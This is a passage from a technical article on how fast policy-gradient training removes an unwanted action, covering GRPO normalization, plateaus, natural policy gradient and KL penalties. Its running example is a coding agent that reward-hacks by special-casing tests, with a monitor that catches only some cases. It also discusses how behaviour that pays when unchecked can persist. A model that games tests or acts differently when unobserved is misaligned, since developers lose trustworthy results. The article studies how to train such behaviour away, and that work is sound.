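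A few months later, *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* proved logarithmic loss for sampled updates with a baseline when rewards and baseline lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is at most Δ/(2K), where Δ is the gap between the best two actions. This limit is proportional to the gap rather than its square, but it is consistent with the earlier result because the new bound also contains a term that does not grow with T but grows exponentially with the number of actions. For ten actions with gaps ranging from 0.01 to 1, the term is above 10²⁴, far more than any run could lose. Lattimore's construction has enough actions for the term to exceed the length of training.

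*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* guarantees logarithmic loss with moderate constants and allows several actions to tie for best, but it requires a very small step size. The step size must be no more than Δ_min²/(120 Δ_max log(nK)), where n is the planned number of updates, K is the number of actions, and Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps. With three actions, gaps of 0.01 and 1, and 100,000 updates, the limit is about 0.00000007. At this step size, the whole training run would move no logit by more than 0.01. Nobody has yet proved an informative bound for training runs of ordinary length with many actions and a small reward gap.

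### Training on groups of answers

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of G answers to a prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Training subtracts this mean from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The calculation below follows directly from this definition. It treats a whole answer as one action with its own logit and leaves out refinements such as limits on the size of an update.

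If the model special-cases with probability p, a group contains at least one special-cased answer with probability 1 − (1−p)^G. For groups of 16:

| Probability per answer | Groups with at least one such answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016%, or 1 in 62,500 |

Suppose one answer in a group of G incurs a penalty of Δ and the others all score the same. The group's mean is then Δ/G below the others' reward, so the penalized answer is Δ(G−1)/G below the mean. The standard deviation is Δ√(G−1)/G. Dividing the answer's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives a normalized advantage of −√(G−1), or −3.87 for a group of 16. Because Δ cancels, a penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantage as a penalty of 100.

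The exact advantage depends on the implementation. Dividing by G−1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation makes the advantage −(G−1)/√G, or −3.75 when G = 16. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero slightly weakens the effect of very small penalties. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives −Δ(G−1)/G, which again depends on the size of the penalty, Δ.

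Normalization also makes the push per penalized answer stronger as the behaviour becomes rarer. If m of the G answers in a group are penalized, each has an advantage of −√((G−m)/m). This is −1 when half of the group special-cases and −√(G−1), the largest penalty possible, when only one answer does. To keep the average push constant, the weight of each penalized answer would have to grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the behaviour's probability. At a probability of one in a million, the weight would have to grow to a million, but in a group of 16 it cannot exceed 3.87.

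The penalized action's probability p therefore still falls as 1/t. Once p is well below 1/G, a fraction of about Gp of the groups contain one special-cased answer. If training averages the update over the group, each such group widens the logit difference by about 2η√(G−1)/G. The average widening per group is then 2η√(G−1)p, compared with 2ηΔp under the exact gradient. So √(G−1) replaces the reward gap Δ, and the residual probability approaches 1/(2η√(G−1)t) after t groups. With a step size of 0.1 and 100,000 groups of 16, that is about 1.3 in 100,000, and doubling the penalty would not change it.

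Normalization affects an occasional penalty differently from a small, consistent one. Suppose the monitor catches one special-cased answer in a hundred and deducts 1 from its reward. Normalization magnifies the penalty when it is applied but does not make it more frequent, so the average push is a hundredth of what it would be if the monitor caught every case. Deducting 0.01 every time lowers the average reward by the same amount, but under normalization it produces a push a hundred times as strong.

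When the monitor misses a special-cased answer, the effect depends on the other answers in the group. If they all solve the task, every answer gets the same score and the group doesn't change the policy. If the task is hard and all the honest attempts fail, the special-cased answer is the only success. Its normalized advantage is +√(G−1), so training reinforces it as strongly as it would have penalized it.

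## Plateaus: when the better action starts out rare

So far, the agent has solved tasks often enough for training to reduce special-casing. If an agent instead starts out special-casing nearly every task and hardly ever attempts an honest fix, solving still earns more reward, but the gradient multiplies the advantage of solving by its tiny probability, so the logit for solving barely changes. Expected reward then stays almost flat for a long time, which is called a *plateau*, and special-casing keeps most of the probability.

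### Climbing back to even odds

With two actions, the logit difference shifts toward solving at a rate proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of special-casing. This rate is the same at p = 0.1 percent as at p = 99.9 percent, so solving takes as long to rise from 0.1 percent to 50 percent as special-casing takes to fall from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. At ηΔ = 0.1, that is about 5,060 updates. An agent that starts out solving only one task in a million needs about 5 million updates to reach 50 percent.

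Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), proved a related lower bound for exact gradients. For any step sizes up to 1, there is a starting policy from which the shortfall stays at or above 0.9Δ for at least C/(Δπ(a\*)) updates, where π(a\*) is the best action's starting probability and C is a positive constant. They also ran 20 simulations with six actions, random rewards and random starting policies. In some runs, the best action's probability had not reached 99 percent after 30,000 updates, and those runs took orders of magnitude longer than the others to reach that level. Larger step sizes and normalized gradients did not solve the problem well, even in simple cases.

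*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways a policy can end up concentrated on a worse action: the environment changes after training converges, pretraining on another task leaves a bad starting policy, or noisy updates push the policy toward the worse action.

A coding agent's better action can start out rare when its developers repair a faulty test suite. Suppose the agent starts at even odds between special-casing the tests and solving the task, and the old tests reward special-casing more for 100,000 updates, with ηΔ = 0.1. The repair then reverses the reward gap. By that point the agent solves only about 5 tasks in 100,000, and it takes another 100,000 updates to return to even odds. If the new gap is only a tenth as large, the return takes a million updates.

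### How a bad third action protects the second-best

A third action can make the plateau much longer. Mei and colleagues simulated exact policy gradient with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.4. In the running example, 1.0 could be the reward for solving the task, 0.9 for special-casing that a monitor occasionally catches, and 0.1 for a broken program that fails most tests.

One comparison used two starting policies that both produce broken programs 94 percent of the time. The policy that started with a 5 percent chance of solving the task and a 1 percent chance of special-casing was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to escape from special-casing.

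The table follows the slow run, using a direct calculation that treats the updates as a continuous process.

| Updates | Solving | Special-casing | Broken programs | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 0.149 |
| 60 | 2% | 87% | 11% | 0.82 |
| 260 | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.894 |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.900 |
| 6,100 | 1% | 99% | 0.05% | 0.901 |
| 7,450 | 10% | 90% | 0.04% | 0.91 |
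| 7,600 | 50% | 50% | 0.03% | 0.95 |

The probability of solving rises a little at first because broken programs lose probability so quickly, but then it falls well below its starting value. Between updates 260 and 6,100, expected reward rises by less than 0.01. A developer watching only the reward would probably conclude that training had finished, when the agent was special-casing 99 percent of its tasks.

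The initial gradients explain the difference between the two runs. In the slow run, the gradient is +0.009 for solving, +0.038 for special-casing and −0.046 for broken programs, so the logit for special-casing rises more than four times as fast as the logit for solving. In the fast run, the gradient is +0.042 for solving and +0.007 for special-casing.

The three gradients always add up to zero. Number the actions 1 to 3 from best to worst. The gradient for special-casing is then minus the sum of the other two, and solving's logit rises at least as fast as special-casing's exactly when

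2π(1)(r(1) − J) ≥ π(3)(J − r(3)).

Once special-casing has nearly all the probability, expected reward J is close to r(2), and the condition becomes

π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))).

With these rewards the right-hand side is 4, so near the special-casing corner, solving must be four times as likely as a broken program before its probability starts to rise. The slow run reaches this ratio at around update 2,000. Mei and colleagues proved that once a three-action policy meets this condition, the best action's probability never falls again. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The fast run starts with a ratio of only 0.05, but J is then far below r(2), and solving still gets the largest push.

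A worse third action raises the threshold because it lowers the expected reward. If the agent only ever solved or special-cased, the expected reward would lie between 0.9 and 1, and special-casing would always have a negative advantage. Broken programs pull the expected reward below 0.9, which makes that advantage positive, so training reinforces special-casing.

Mei and Osband (2026) call this *self-trapping* in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The common action's logit receives nearly all of its small advantage, while the best action's larger advantage is multiplied by a probability close to zero. The same thing happens in a GRPO group of fifteen special-cased programs and one broken one. The fifteen score above the group's mean, so training makes special-casing more likely.

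The continuous calculation also shows how the delay grows. If solving starts much rarer than special-casing, the number of updates before it becomes the more likely of the two is approximately

(r(2) − r(3)) π(2)π(3) / (6ηπ(1)²Δ²),

where the probabilities are the starting ones and Δ is r(1) − r(2). With only two actions, the number is about 1/(2ηπ(1)Δ). The bad action therefore roughly squares the dependence on solving's starting probability and on the reward gap. The reason is that solving's probability first falls to a minimum proportional to the square of its starting value.

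If solving starts at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent in the slow run, its probability drops to about 1 in 50,000, and it needs about 1.5 million updates to overtake special-casing. Without broken programs, it would need about 12,700 updates. With m bad actions that all start out reasonably common, the delay grows as (1/π(1))^(m+1), so it can increase exponentially with the number of actions.

### Delay along a chain of decisions

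Delays can also compound when a task involves many decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021, revised 2022), Li, Wei and colleagues constructed a task where this happens even though training uses exact gradients, every state has at most three actions, all actions start out equally likely, and episodes start in every state equally often.

Their result depends on the number of states, |S|, and on the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. For any discount factor γ above 0.96, a small enough step size and enough states, there is a task in which the average shortfall stays above 0.07 for at least

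(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a shortfall of 0.07 is only moderate accuracy. The number of states is raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

The task is a chain of states. In a typical state, the agent can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5. It can also continue down the chain, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward close to 1 if the agent acts well from then on. A third action gives slightly less reward than stopping but has a small chance of moving the agent two states further down the chain.

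Continuing is the best choice in every state, but only if the agent also continues in later states. Until the agent learns to do this, continuing has a negative advantage, and training makes it rarer. When the value of the state two steps down rises, the third option becomes slightly better than stopping and ends up with most of the probability. Continuing then has to recover from a very low probability, much as solving does in the three-action example.

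The longer the later states take to learn, the rarer continuing becomes in the earlier ones. Li and colleagues show that the number of updates a state needs is at least about the number needed by the state two steps later, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates and the constants were 1, the states two, four and six steps earlier would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

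Something similar could happen to a coding agent if carefully diagnosing a bug increased the agent's reward only when it could also write a correct patch. While its patches were poor, training would favour skipping the diagnosis, so the better strategy would be rare by the time the patches improved.

The theorem shows that such a task exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks resemble it. At γ = 0.99, the theorem applies only when the number of states is at least a constant times a trillion. The construction makes the end of the chain slow to learn by splitting it into many identical copies, each with its own logits and a small share of the visits. A neural network would normally learn identical copies together, and a pretrained language model doesn't start with all actions equally likely.

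But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that softmax policy gradient reaches even moderate accuracy in a reasonable time. In this task, the best action becomes so rare that the 1/t upper bound of Mei and colleagues is too loose to be useful. Natural policy gradient, a different update rule, has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of states.

### Mediocre rewards

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how a policy becomes concentrated on a second-best output. Their main theorem assumes training with exact gradients on a single prompt, with a separate logit for each possible output. One output has the highest reward, one "mediocre" output has a reward between the policy's starting average and the highest, and all others have rewards below the starting average.

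If the best output starts out rare enough compared with a mediocre one, the policy first moves almost all its probability to the mediocre output and stalls there. Giving the mediocre output the lowest possible reward lets the policy move directly to the best one. The difference between the two training times can be arbitrarily large.

The proof guarantees much less in relative terms. Let p₀ be the best output's starting probability. Ignoring constants, training takes at least p₀^(−14/13) units of time with the mediocre reward and at most 1/p₀ without it. When p₀ is one in a million, the ratio of these bounds is only about 3. The calculation for three actions gives a delay proportional to 1/p₀², which suggests that the true effect is often much larger.

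In the slow run above, special-casing earns a mediocre reward of 0.9. If a stricter monitor lowered that reward to 0.1, solving would reach 50 percent after about 165 updates instead of 7,600. A harsher penalty can therefore help far more here than late in training, when special-casing is already rare and doubling the penalty at best halves what remains. Shang and colleagues classify this kind of mistake as a harmful reward error. An output with low true value gets a mediocre reward, which slows learning even though it is too low to make that output optimal.

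Mistaken rewards for outputs that start out very rare provably hardly affect the policy over a limited period of training, even with exact gradients. This agrees with the earlier finding that the size of the penalty barely matters for a rarely chosen action.

They also tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other cases, partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The all-or-nothing reward can work only if the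 model sometimes follows both instructions.

Shared parameters can weaken or strengthen this effect. In the paper's linear model, each output has a list of features, and outputs with similar features gain probability together. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, the policy can move towards the mediocre one without necessarily taking longer to reach the best. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best output. For a coding agent, the effect would depend largely on whether special-cased programs and honest fixes are similar enough that training on one makes the other more likely.

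### Remedies and their limits

As a remedy, Mei and colleagues proposed replacing the softmax with the *escort transform*, which makes an action's probability proportional to |θ(a)|^q for some q ≥ 1. The gradient then contains the factor π(a)^(1−1/q) instead of π(a). For an action with a probability of one in a million, this factor is a thousandth when q = 2, compared with a millionth under the softmax. When q = 1, the factor disappears.

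For q = 1 and q ≥ 2, with suitable step sizes, they bound the shortfall after t updates by

9K^(1/q) / (c^(2−2/q) t),

where K is the number of actions and c is, as before, the best action's lowest probability during training. With three actions and c = 0.001, this is about 15,600/t for q = 2, compared with 5,000,000/t for the softmax. But the final decline is still proportional to 1/t, and the factor K^(1/q) grows with the number of actions. At q = 1 and 50,000 actions, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, the bound is 450,000/t. In addition, a pretrained language model's logits are fitted to the softmax, so switching to the escort transform would change all its output probabilities.

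Garg and colleagues keep the softmax but change how a sampled action updates the logits. REINFORCE multiplies the change in the sampled action's logit by 1 − π(a), which is almost zero when that action has nearly all the probability. Their estimator drops this factor and changes only the sampled action's logit, by η(R − B), where η is the learning rate, R is the reward and B is the baseline. When B equals the expected reward, the average update is the same as REINFORCE's.

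Noise in the rewards now moves the common action's logit up and down at random, which can eventually move the policy out of the corner. A baseline that is too high helps more reliably, because every draw then lowers that logit. The method helps little if rewards are noiseless and the baseline is accurate. Averaging over large batches also weakens the random movement, and a baseline that is too low can push the policy further into the corner.

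Mei and Osband instead target self-trapping directly. Their *Delightful Policy Gradient* multiplies each action's contribution to the update by a weight between 0 and 1:

w(a) = σ(−A(a) log π(a) / T).

Here A(a) is the action's advantage, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, and T is an adjustable temperature. Rare actions with negative advantages get weights near 0. At T = 1, a broken program with a probability of one in a thousand and an advantage of −0.8 has a weight of 0.004. An equally rare solution with an advantage of +0.1 has a weight of 0.67. Broken programs therefore almost stop reinforcing special-casing.

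In the limit of zero temperature, the method ignores every action with a negative advantage. Mei and Osband prove that the policy then either gives the best action at least as much probability as the common one, or leaves the region near the corner, within a time of

(4K/(Δε)) · log(π(j)/π(1)).

Here j is the common action, Δ is its reward gap to the best action, and ε is the total starting probability of all actions other than j. The paper describes this time as logarithmic in the starting ratio of the two probabilities. But the theorem also requires the best action's starting probability, π(1), to be at least ε/K, so ε is at most Kπ(1). The bound is therefore at least 4/(Δπ(1)) times the logarithm, and it grows at least in inverse proportion to π(1).

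With two actions, the zero-temperature method is no faster near the corner than ordinary policy gradient, because both widen the logit difference by about 2ηΔπ(1) per update. The method removes the extra delay caused by bad actions, but not the delay caused by the better action being rare. Once the policy has escaped the corner, its shortfall still shrinks only as 1/t.

Their simulations fit this account. With three actions and rewards of 1, 1−Δ and 0, they reduced the gap Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. Ordinary policy gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, while the new method's grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ.

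They also trained a small neural network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, then retrained it with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. After 10,000 steps of retraining, the new method's error was about the same however long the initial bad training had lasted, while ordinary policy gradient did worse after longer bad training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test self-trapping as the theory describes it, because no answer earned less than the wrong one the network had learned.

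When situations share parameters, the weighting can even preserve an action that ordinary training would remove. In Mei and Osband's example, two situations are equally frequent, and one parameter sets the probability of an action in both. The action's reward is 10 in one situation and -100 in the other, while the alternative's reward is always 0. A coding agent could face similar payoffs if special-casing brought a small gain when nobody was checking and a large penalty when someone was.

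Ordinary policy gradient drives the action's probability towards zero because the action loses 45 on average. The zero-temperature method leaves out the direct penalty for the action, and the probability settles at 1/11, or about 9 percent. At T = 1, the probability settles at about 12 percent, and further training does not reduce it.

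## Update rules and policy classes that remove actions faster

The escort transform and the Delightful Policy Gradient can shorten a plateau, but under both, the penalized action's probability still eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. Other methods remove the action far faster. Some change only the gradient and others replace only the softmax, so the slow decay comes from combining the softmax with the plain gradient rather than from learning by reward in general. With exact gradients these methods are faster by a very large margin, but much of that advantage depends on knowing the rewards of actions that the agent hardly ever takes.

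### Extinction rates for dominated actions

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm study learners that keep a running score for each action, the total payoff it would have earned so far. The policy is the set of probabilities that maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, the sum of h(π(a)) over all actions. If the scores are multiplied by the step size η, the gap between the scores for solving and special-casing grows by ηΔ per update, however rare special-casing has become.

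The function h determines how large a lead it takes to push special-casing down to a probability p. With two actions, the lead must equal h′(1−p) − h′(p), where h′ is the slope of h:

- For h(x) = x²/2, the required lead is 1 − 2p. A lead of 1 brings p to exactly zero.
- For h(x) = x log x, it is log((1−p)/p), and the policy is the familiar softmax of the scores. One in a million takes a lead of 13.8.
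- For h(x) = −log x, it is 1/p − 1/(1−p). One in a million takes a lead of about a million.

The quadratic has a finite slope at zero, so a finite lead can overcome it. The other two slopes are infinite there, and the last one grows much faster as p shrinks. The table gives the resulting decay rates for a strictly dominated action. Its last column is a direct calculation for two actions with exact gradients, equal starting probabilities and ηΔ = 0.1.

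| Rule | h(x) | Decay of the dominated action | Updates to reach one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | x²/2 | zero in finite time | 10 |
| Replicator | x log x | exponential | about 140 |
| q-replicator, q = 1/2 | 4(x − √x) | 1/t² | about 20,000 |
| Log-barrier | −log x | 1/t | about 10 million |
| Softmax policy gradient | see below | 1/t | about 5 million |

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove the rates for projection and the replicator rules, and state the log-barrier rate without proof. They also point out that a designer can choose the extinction rate first and derive h from it.

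They do not analyse softmax policy gradient, so its place next to the log-barrier rule is inferred from its equation. Near the corner, the log-barrier rule lowers p at the rate ηΔp², and softmax policy gradient lowers it at the rate 2ηΔp². Under both, p therefore falls as 1/t, but twice as fast under softmax policy gradient. For two actions, the correspondence is exact if h(p) = p log p − ½ log p, because the required lead is then x + sinh x, where x is the logit difference, as in the solution for exact gradients. The p log p term alone would give exponential decay, but the barrier term, −½ log p, dominates once p is small. With more than two actions, only the 1/t rate carries over, because under softmax policy gradient each inferior action's decline also depends on all the other actions.

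### Natural policy gradient

The replicator rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. In a softmax policy, it changes each action's logit by ηA(a), where A(a) is the action's advantage. The plain gradient changes the logit by ηπ(a)A(a).

*Natural policy gradient* makes the same update when every action has its own logit. It measures step size by the change in the probabilities, whereas the plain gradient uses the change in the logits. A large change in a rare action's logit barely alters the probabilities, so natural policy gradient can move that logit much further.

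Liu and colleagues work through a case with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0. Each update divides the shortfall by 1 + (1−p)(exp(η) − 1), which approaches exp(η) as p, the probability of special-casing, shrinks. At η = 0.1, that probability halves about every seven updates, no matter how small it already is. They also prove that the shortfall shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per update for any constant step size, even in tasks with many states. Optimization researchers call this *linear convergence*, although the error falls exponentially with the number of updates.

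The size of the penalty also matters much more under natural policy gradient than under the plain gradient. If the odds of special-casing start even, they are exp(−ηΔt) after t updates, so doubling the penalty squares them, turning odds of one in a thousand into one in a million. With the monitor that catches one special-cased solution in a hundred, natural policy gradient takes about 14,000 updates to reach odds of one in a million, while the plain gradient takes about 500 million.

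Natural policy gradient also nearly eliminates the long plateau caused by broken programs, which lasted about 7,600 updates under the plain gradient. The logit for solving rises by 0.04 per update relative to the logit for special-casing, regardless of how probable broken programs are, and the two actions become equally probable after about 40 updates.

However, reversing a learned preference is no faster than learning it. If a faulty test suite rewards special-casing for 100,000 updates at ηΔ = 0.1, the logit difference reaches 10,000, and undoing it at the same rate takes another 100,000 updates.

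A neural network computes its logits from shared parameters, so an update can't simply add each action's advantage to its logit. Neural Replicator Dynamics, a method developed for learning in games, changes the parameters in the direction that moves each logit in proportion to its action's advantage, without the factor π(a). Liu and colleagues note that PPO, a common method for training language models, is also closely related to natural policy gradient. But the exponential rate assumes that the advantage of every action is known, and language model training has only the answers the model produced.

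### What happens with sampled actions

A fast update rule still depends on evidence about the penalized action. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a standard payoff estimate for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. It divides that payoff by the action's probability and counts every other action's payoff as zero. The division compensates for how rarely a low-probability action's score changes, so the estimate is correct on average.

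But the estimate has high variance when an action is rare. Suppose training measures rewards relative to the reward for solving, so that solving has a payoff of zero and special-casing has a payoff of −Δ. If the policy special-cases with a probability of one in a million, the estimate for special-casing is −1,000,000Δ when that action is sampled and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 1,000Δ, a thousand times the size of the true payoff.

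In a direct calculation with ηΔ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the first draw of special-casing widens the logit difference by 0.2, and each later draw widens it by more. After nine draws, special-casing has a probability of 1 in 6,900. The tenth draw widens the difference by almost 700, which practically eliminates the action. Reaching that point takes about 7,000 episodes on average, far fewer than the 5 million episodes of ordinary sampled training. The first nine draws take about 90 of those 7,000 episodes, and the rest are spent waiting for the tenth. The rule has no effect in a run that never draws special-casing.

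The same jumps can eliminate the wrong action. If solving has a probability of 1 percent and one attempt fails through bad luck, the estimate gives that failure 100 times the weight. Leaving out the baseline can also eliminate the wrong action. Suppose special-casing earns 0.9 and solving earns 1, solving starts at 1 percent, and η = 0.1. Each draw of special-casing then raises its own logit by about 0.09, so solving loses almost 9 percent of its probability each time the agent special-cases instead. In about 89 percent of runs, the agent would never try solving, however long training lasted.

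Ordinary REINFORCE with a constant step size avoids this failure because it never permanently stops sampling either action. The slow decay keeps a rarely sampled action available long enough for training to correct a mistake, so a developer who removes the slow decay loses some of this protection.

### Growing steps and faster unlearning

Another option is to keep the plain gradient and increase the step size as the gradient shrinks. Liu and colleagues prove linear convergence when the step size is at least a constant C divided by the largest entry of the gradient. With many states, the divisor is the smallest of the states' largest entries, counting only states where the gradient is not zero. If there are two actions and the step size equals this minimum, each update widens the logit difference by 2C. At C = 0.1, the probability of special-casing falls from one half to one in a million in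 69 updates.

Their theorem guarantees only a 2.3 percent drop in the shortfall per update in this example, but the actual drop late in training is about 18 percent. The guarantee also weakens proportionally as the best action's lowest probability during training falls, so a bad start can make it nearly useless.

By the end of those 69 updates, the step size is about 100,000 for a reward gap of 1. This is safe with the exact gradient, which is tiny by then, but not with a sampled gradient, because a single draw of special-casing would widen the logit difference by 200,000. GRPO avoids such jumps because the group size caps the weight of a rare answer.

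*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) focuses on unlearning, because early training on a chain of decisions often reinforces actions that turn out to be wrong. Its *cross-entropy update* treats the action that currently looks best, a*, as the right answer to a classification problem. The update raises the logit of a* by η(1 − π(a*)) and lowers the logit of every other action a by ηπ(a), regardless of how much better a* looks.

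Under the cross-entropy update, the preferred action's logit rises at nearly the maximum rate when that action is rare. The paper proves that if n updates have favoured one of two actions, the plain gradient needs at least n updates to undo them, while the cross-entropy update needs at most 2 + log(1 + 2ηn)/η. In the faulty test suite example, with 100,000 updates at η = 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the cross-entropy update needs at most about 100 updates after the repair, and the plain gradient needs at least 100,000. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t throughout, the plain gradient needs at least 298,000.

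The cross-entropy update does not speed up the final removal of a penalized action. With two actions, it widens the logit difference by 2ηp, so reaching a probability of one in a million takes about 5 million updates at η = 0.1. Laroche and Tachet des Combes consider a 1/t decline fast enough because the best achievable total loss grows logarithmically anyway. That standard is sensible for the reward collected during training, but the remaining probability may still be too high for a behaviour that could do serious harm in one episode.

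The update can also lower expected reward when the inferior actions have unequal probabilities, so Laroche and Tachet des Combes propose a modified version that penalizes all of them equally. Both versions are biased when they rely on sampled rewards, because they ignore the size of the difference between actions and so respond fully to differences that are only noise. The researchers therefore recommend updating all actions at once using learned estimates of their values, although the estimate for an action the agent has never tried is only a guess.

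In their experiments, one task was a chain of states in which leaving early gave a reward and walking to the end gave a larger one. The cross-entropy updates learned to walk to the end much sooner than the plain gradient did, especially on long chains. On randomly generated tasks that required little planning, however, the cross-entropy updates were the slowest methods when training used little or no separate exploration.

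### Permanent shares from entropy and KL penalties

Developers often add an *entropy bonus* to the reward, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many actions. The bonus is the policy's entropy, −Σπ(a) log π(a), multiplied by a temperature τ. Mei and colleagues proved that training with this bonus converges exponentially fast, but to softmax(r/τ), where r is the vector of action rewards. This policy still gives inferior actions some probability. With two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the odds of taking the worse one are exp(−Δ/τ), or about 4.5 in 100,000 for Δ = 1 and τ = 0.1.

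Exponential convergence can also be very slow, because the exponent in the theorem contains a lower bound on the smallest action probability. For two actions the bonus changes the widening of the logit difference x from 2ηp(1−p)Δ to

2ηp(1−p)(Δ − τx).

Once special-casing is the less likely action, x is positive and the bonus slows the removal of special-casing. At η = 0.1, the plain gradient lowers special-casing's probability to 4.5 in 100,000 after about 110,000 updates and continues to reduce it. With the bonus, x approaches a limit, and near that limit each tenfold reduction of the remaining distance takes about 2.5 million updates. The bonus helps on a plateau, where x is negative. If solving starts at a probability of one in a million, its logit initially gains on special-casing's about 2.4 times as fast with the bonus as without it.

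Lowering τ during training would remove the probability that special-casing keeps permanently when τ is fixed. With τ = αΔ/log t, the target policy's odds of special-casing fall as t^(−1/α), which is faster than 1/t when α is below 1. Mei and colleagues saw this kind of faster convergence in simulations with a rescaled update, but could not complete the proof.

Language-model training more often uses a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ the reference policy, the optimum is

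π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

The odds of special-casing at the optimum are therefore its odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(−Δ/β). If the reference model special-cases 1 percent of the time, a gap of 1 with β = 0.1 reduces that share to about 1 in 2.2 million. With the rarely vigilant monitor's gap of 0.01 and the same β, the share only drops to 0.9 percent, and further training would not lower it. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.01, the optimal share is below 10⁻⁴⁰, so training's slow approach to the optimum determines the residual probability and the KL penalty hardly matters.

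### Policies that reach exactly zero

*Projected policy gradient* stores action probabilities directly instead of logits. Each update moves them along the gradient, then replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that the method reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of updates. For a single decision with a reward gap of 1 and a step size of 0.1, once the shortfall falls below about 4.5 percent, the next update sets the probability of special-casing to exactly zero.

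For neural networks, the closest equivalent is *sparsemax*, which converts logits to probabilities by the same kind of projection. With two actions, each increase in the logit difference lowers the probability of special-casing by half that amount, until the probability reaches zero. Plain gradient training at ηΔ = 0.1 therefore takes 10 updates to reduce the probability from 0.5 to zero.

As Laroche and Tachet des Combes point out, sparsemax gives no gradient to an action whose probability is zero. Projected policy gradient can still bring such an action back if the action is now estimated to be the better one. They considered adapting this ability to neural networks an open problem in 2022. Even with separate probabilities for each state, the agent needs some source of information about an action it never takes. When they ran the chain task without separate exploration, projected policy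 gradient did no better than softmax policy gradient, which they attributed to large steps ending its exploration too soon. If a faulty test suite had driven the probability of honest solving to zero, an agent trained only on its own actions could not discover that the tests were now sound.

Developers can set the probabilities of some actions to zero when the model is used, without changing the trained softmax. *Action masking* sets the logits of forbidden actions to minus infinity. *Truncated decoding* samples only from the most likely tokens, such as the top 40 or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches 95 percent. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token.

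All three work on tokens, but no single token corresponds to special-casing. A program can check for the tested inputs with a conditional statement, a lookup table or a comparison inside a helper function, and legitimate programs use the same constructs. Masking every token that could begin such code would make ordinary programming impossible, while masking only a few would leave other ways to write it.

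Truncation can fail to remove a behaviour even when that behaviour is very rare. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely tokens twenty times in a row, and only one of the million or so possible sequences special-cases the tests. That sequence has a probability of about one in a million, but each of its tokens has a probability of one half, which is too high for truncation to remove it.

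Greedy decoding can make an occasional behaviour certain. Suppose every special-cased program begins with the same token, which has a probability of 40 percent, and honest programs begin with either of two other tokens, at 30 percent each. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it special-cases every time. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one fixed output instead of a small probability of a bad one, so the relevant measure becomes the share of prompts whose output is bad.

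Masking is more effective when the forbidden behaviour is a specific operation. A coding environment that denies write access to the test files prevents the agent from editing them, whatever tokens it produces, but the agent can still special-case the tests in its solution.

### Whether rounding removes the remainder

Limited numerical precision can round a small enough probability to zero without any special method, but exact softmax policy gradient takes very long to reach that point. In single precision, the logit difference must exceed about 100, which would take about 10⁴⁴ updates from equal probabilities with ηΔ = 0.1. Half precision rounds probabilities below roughly 3 in 100 million to zero, which would still take about 170 million updates. Natural policy gradient, by contrast, would pass a difference of 100 after 1,000 updates, so rounding could plausibly bring the probability to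 zero.

With the plain gradient, rounding can stop the penalized action's probability from falling further. Single precision represents numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of about 0.0000005, and a change of less than half a step has no effect. If both logits start at zero, they are near 6.5 and −6.5 when the probability of special-casing has fallen to 2.4 in a million. Each exact update is then too small to change either logit, so the probability stays there. The table's figure of 5 million updates therefore requires more precise arithmetic.

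Sampled training doesn't stall this way, because each sample of special-casing still lowers that action's logit by about 0.1. The action's probability keeps falling as long as the agent keeps sampling it.

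## Experiments with neural networks and language models

The theory so far assumes a separate logit for each action in each situation, but a neural network computes its logits from shared weights. A penalty can therefore reduce gaming in situations that training never covered, suppress the same behaviour where it is wanted, or have no effect in some situations.

### How a penalty spreads between situations

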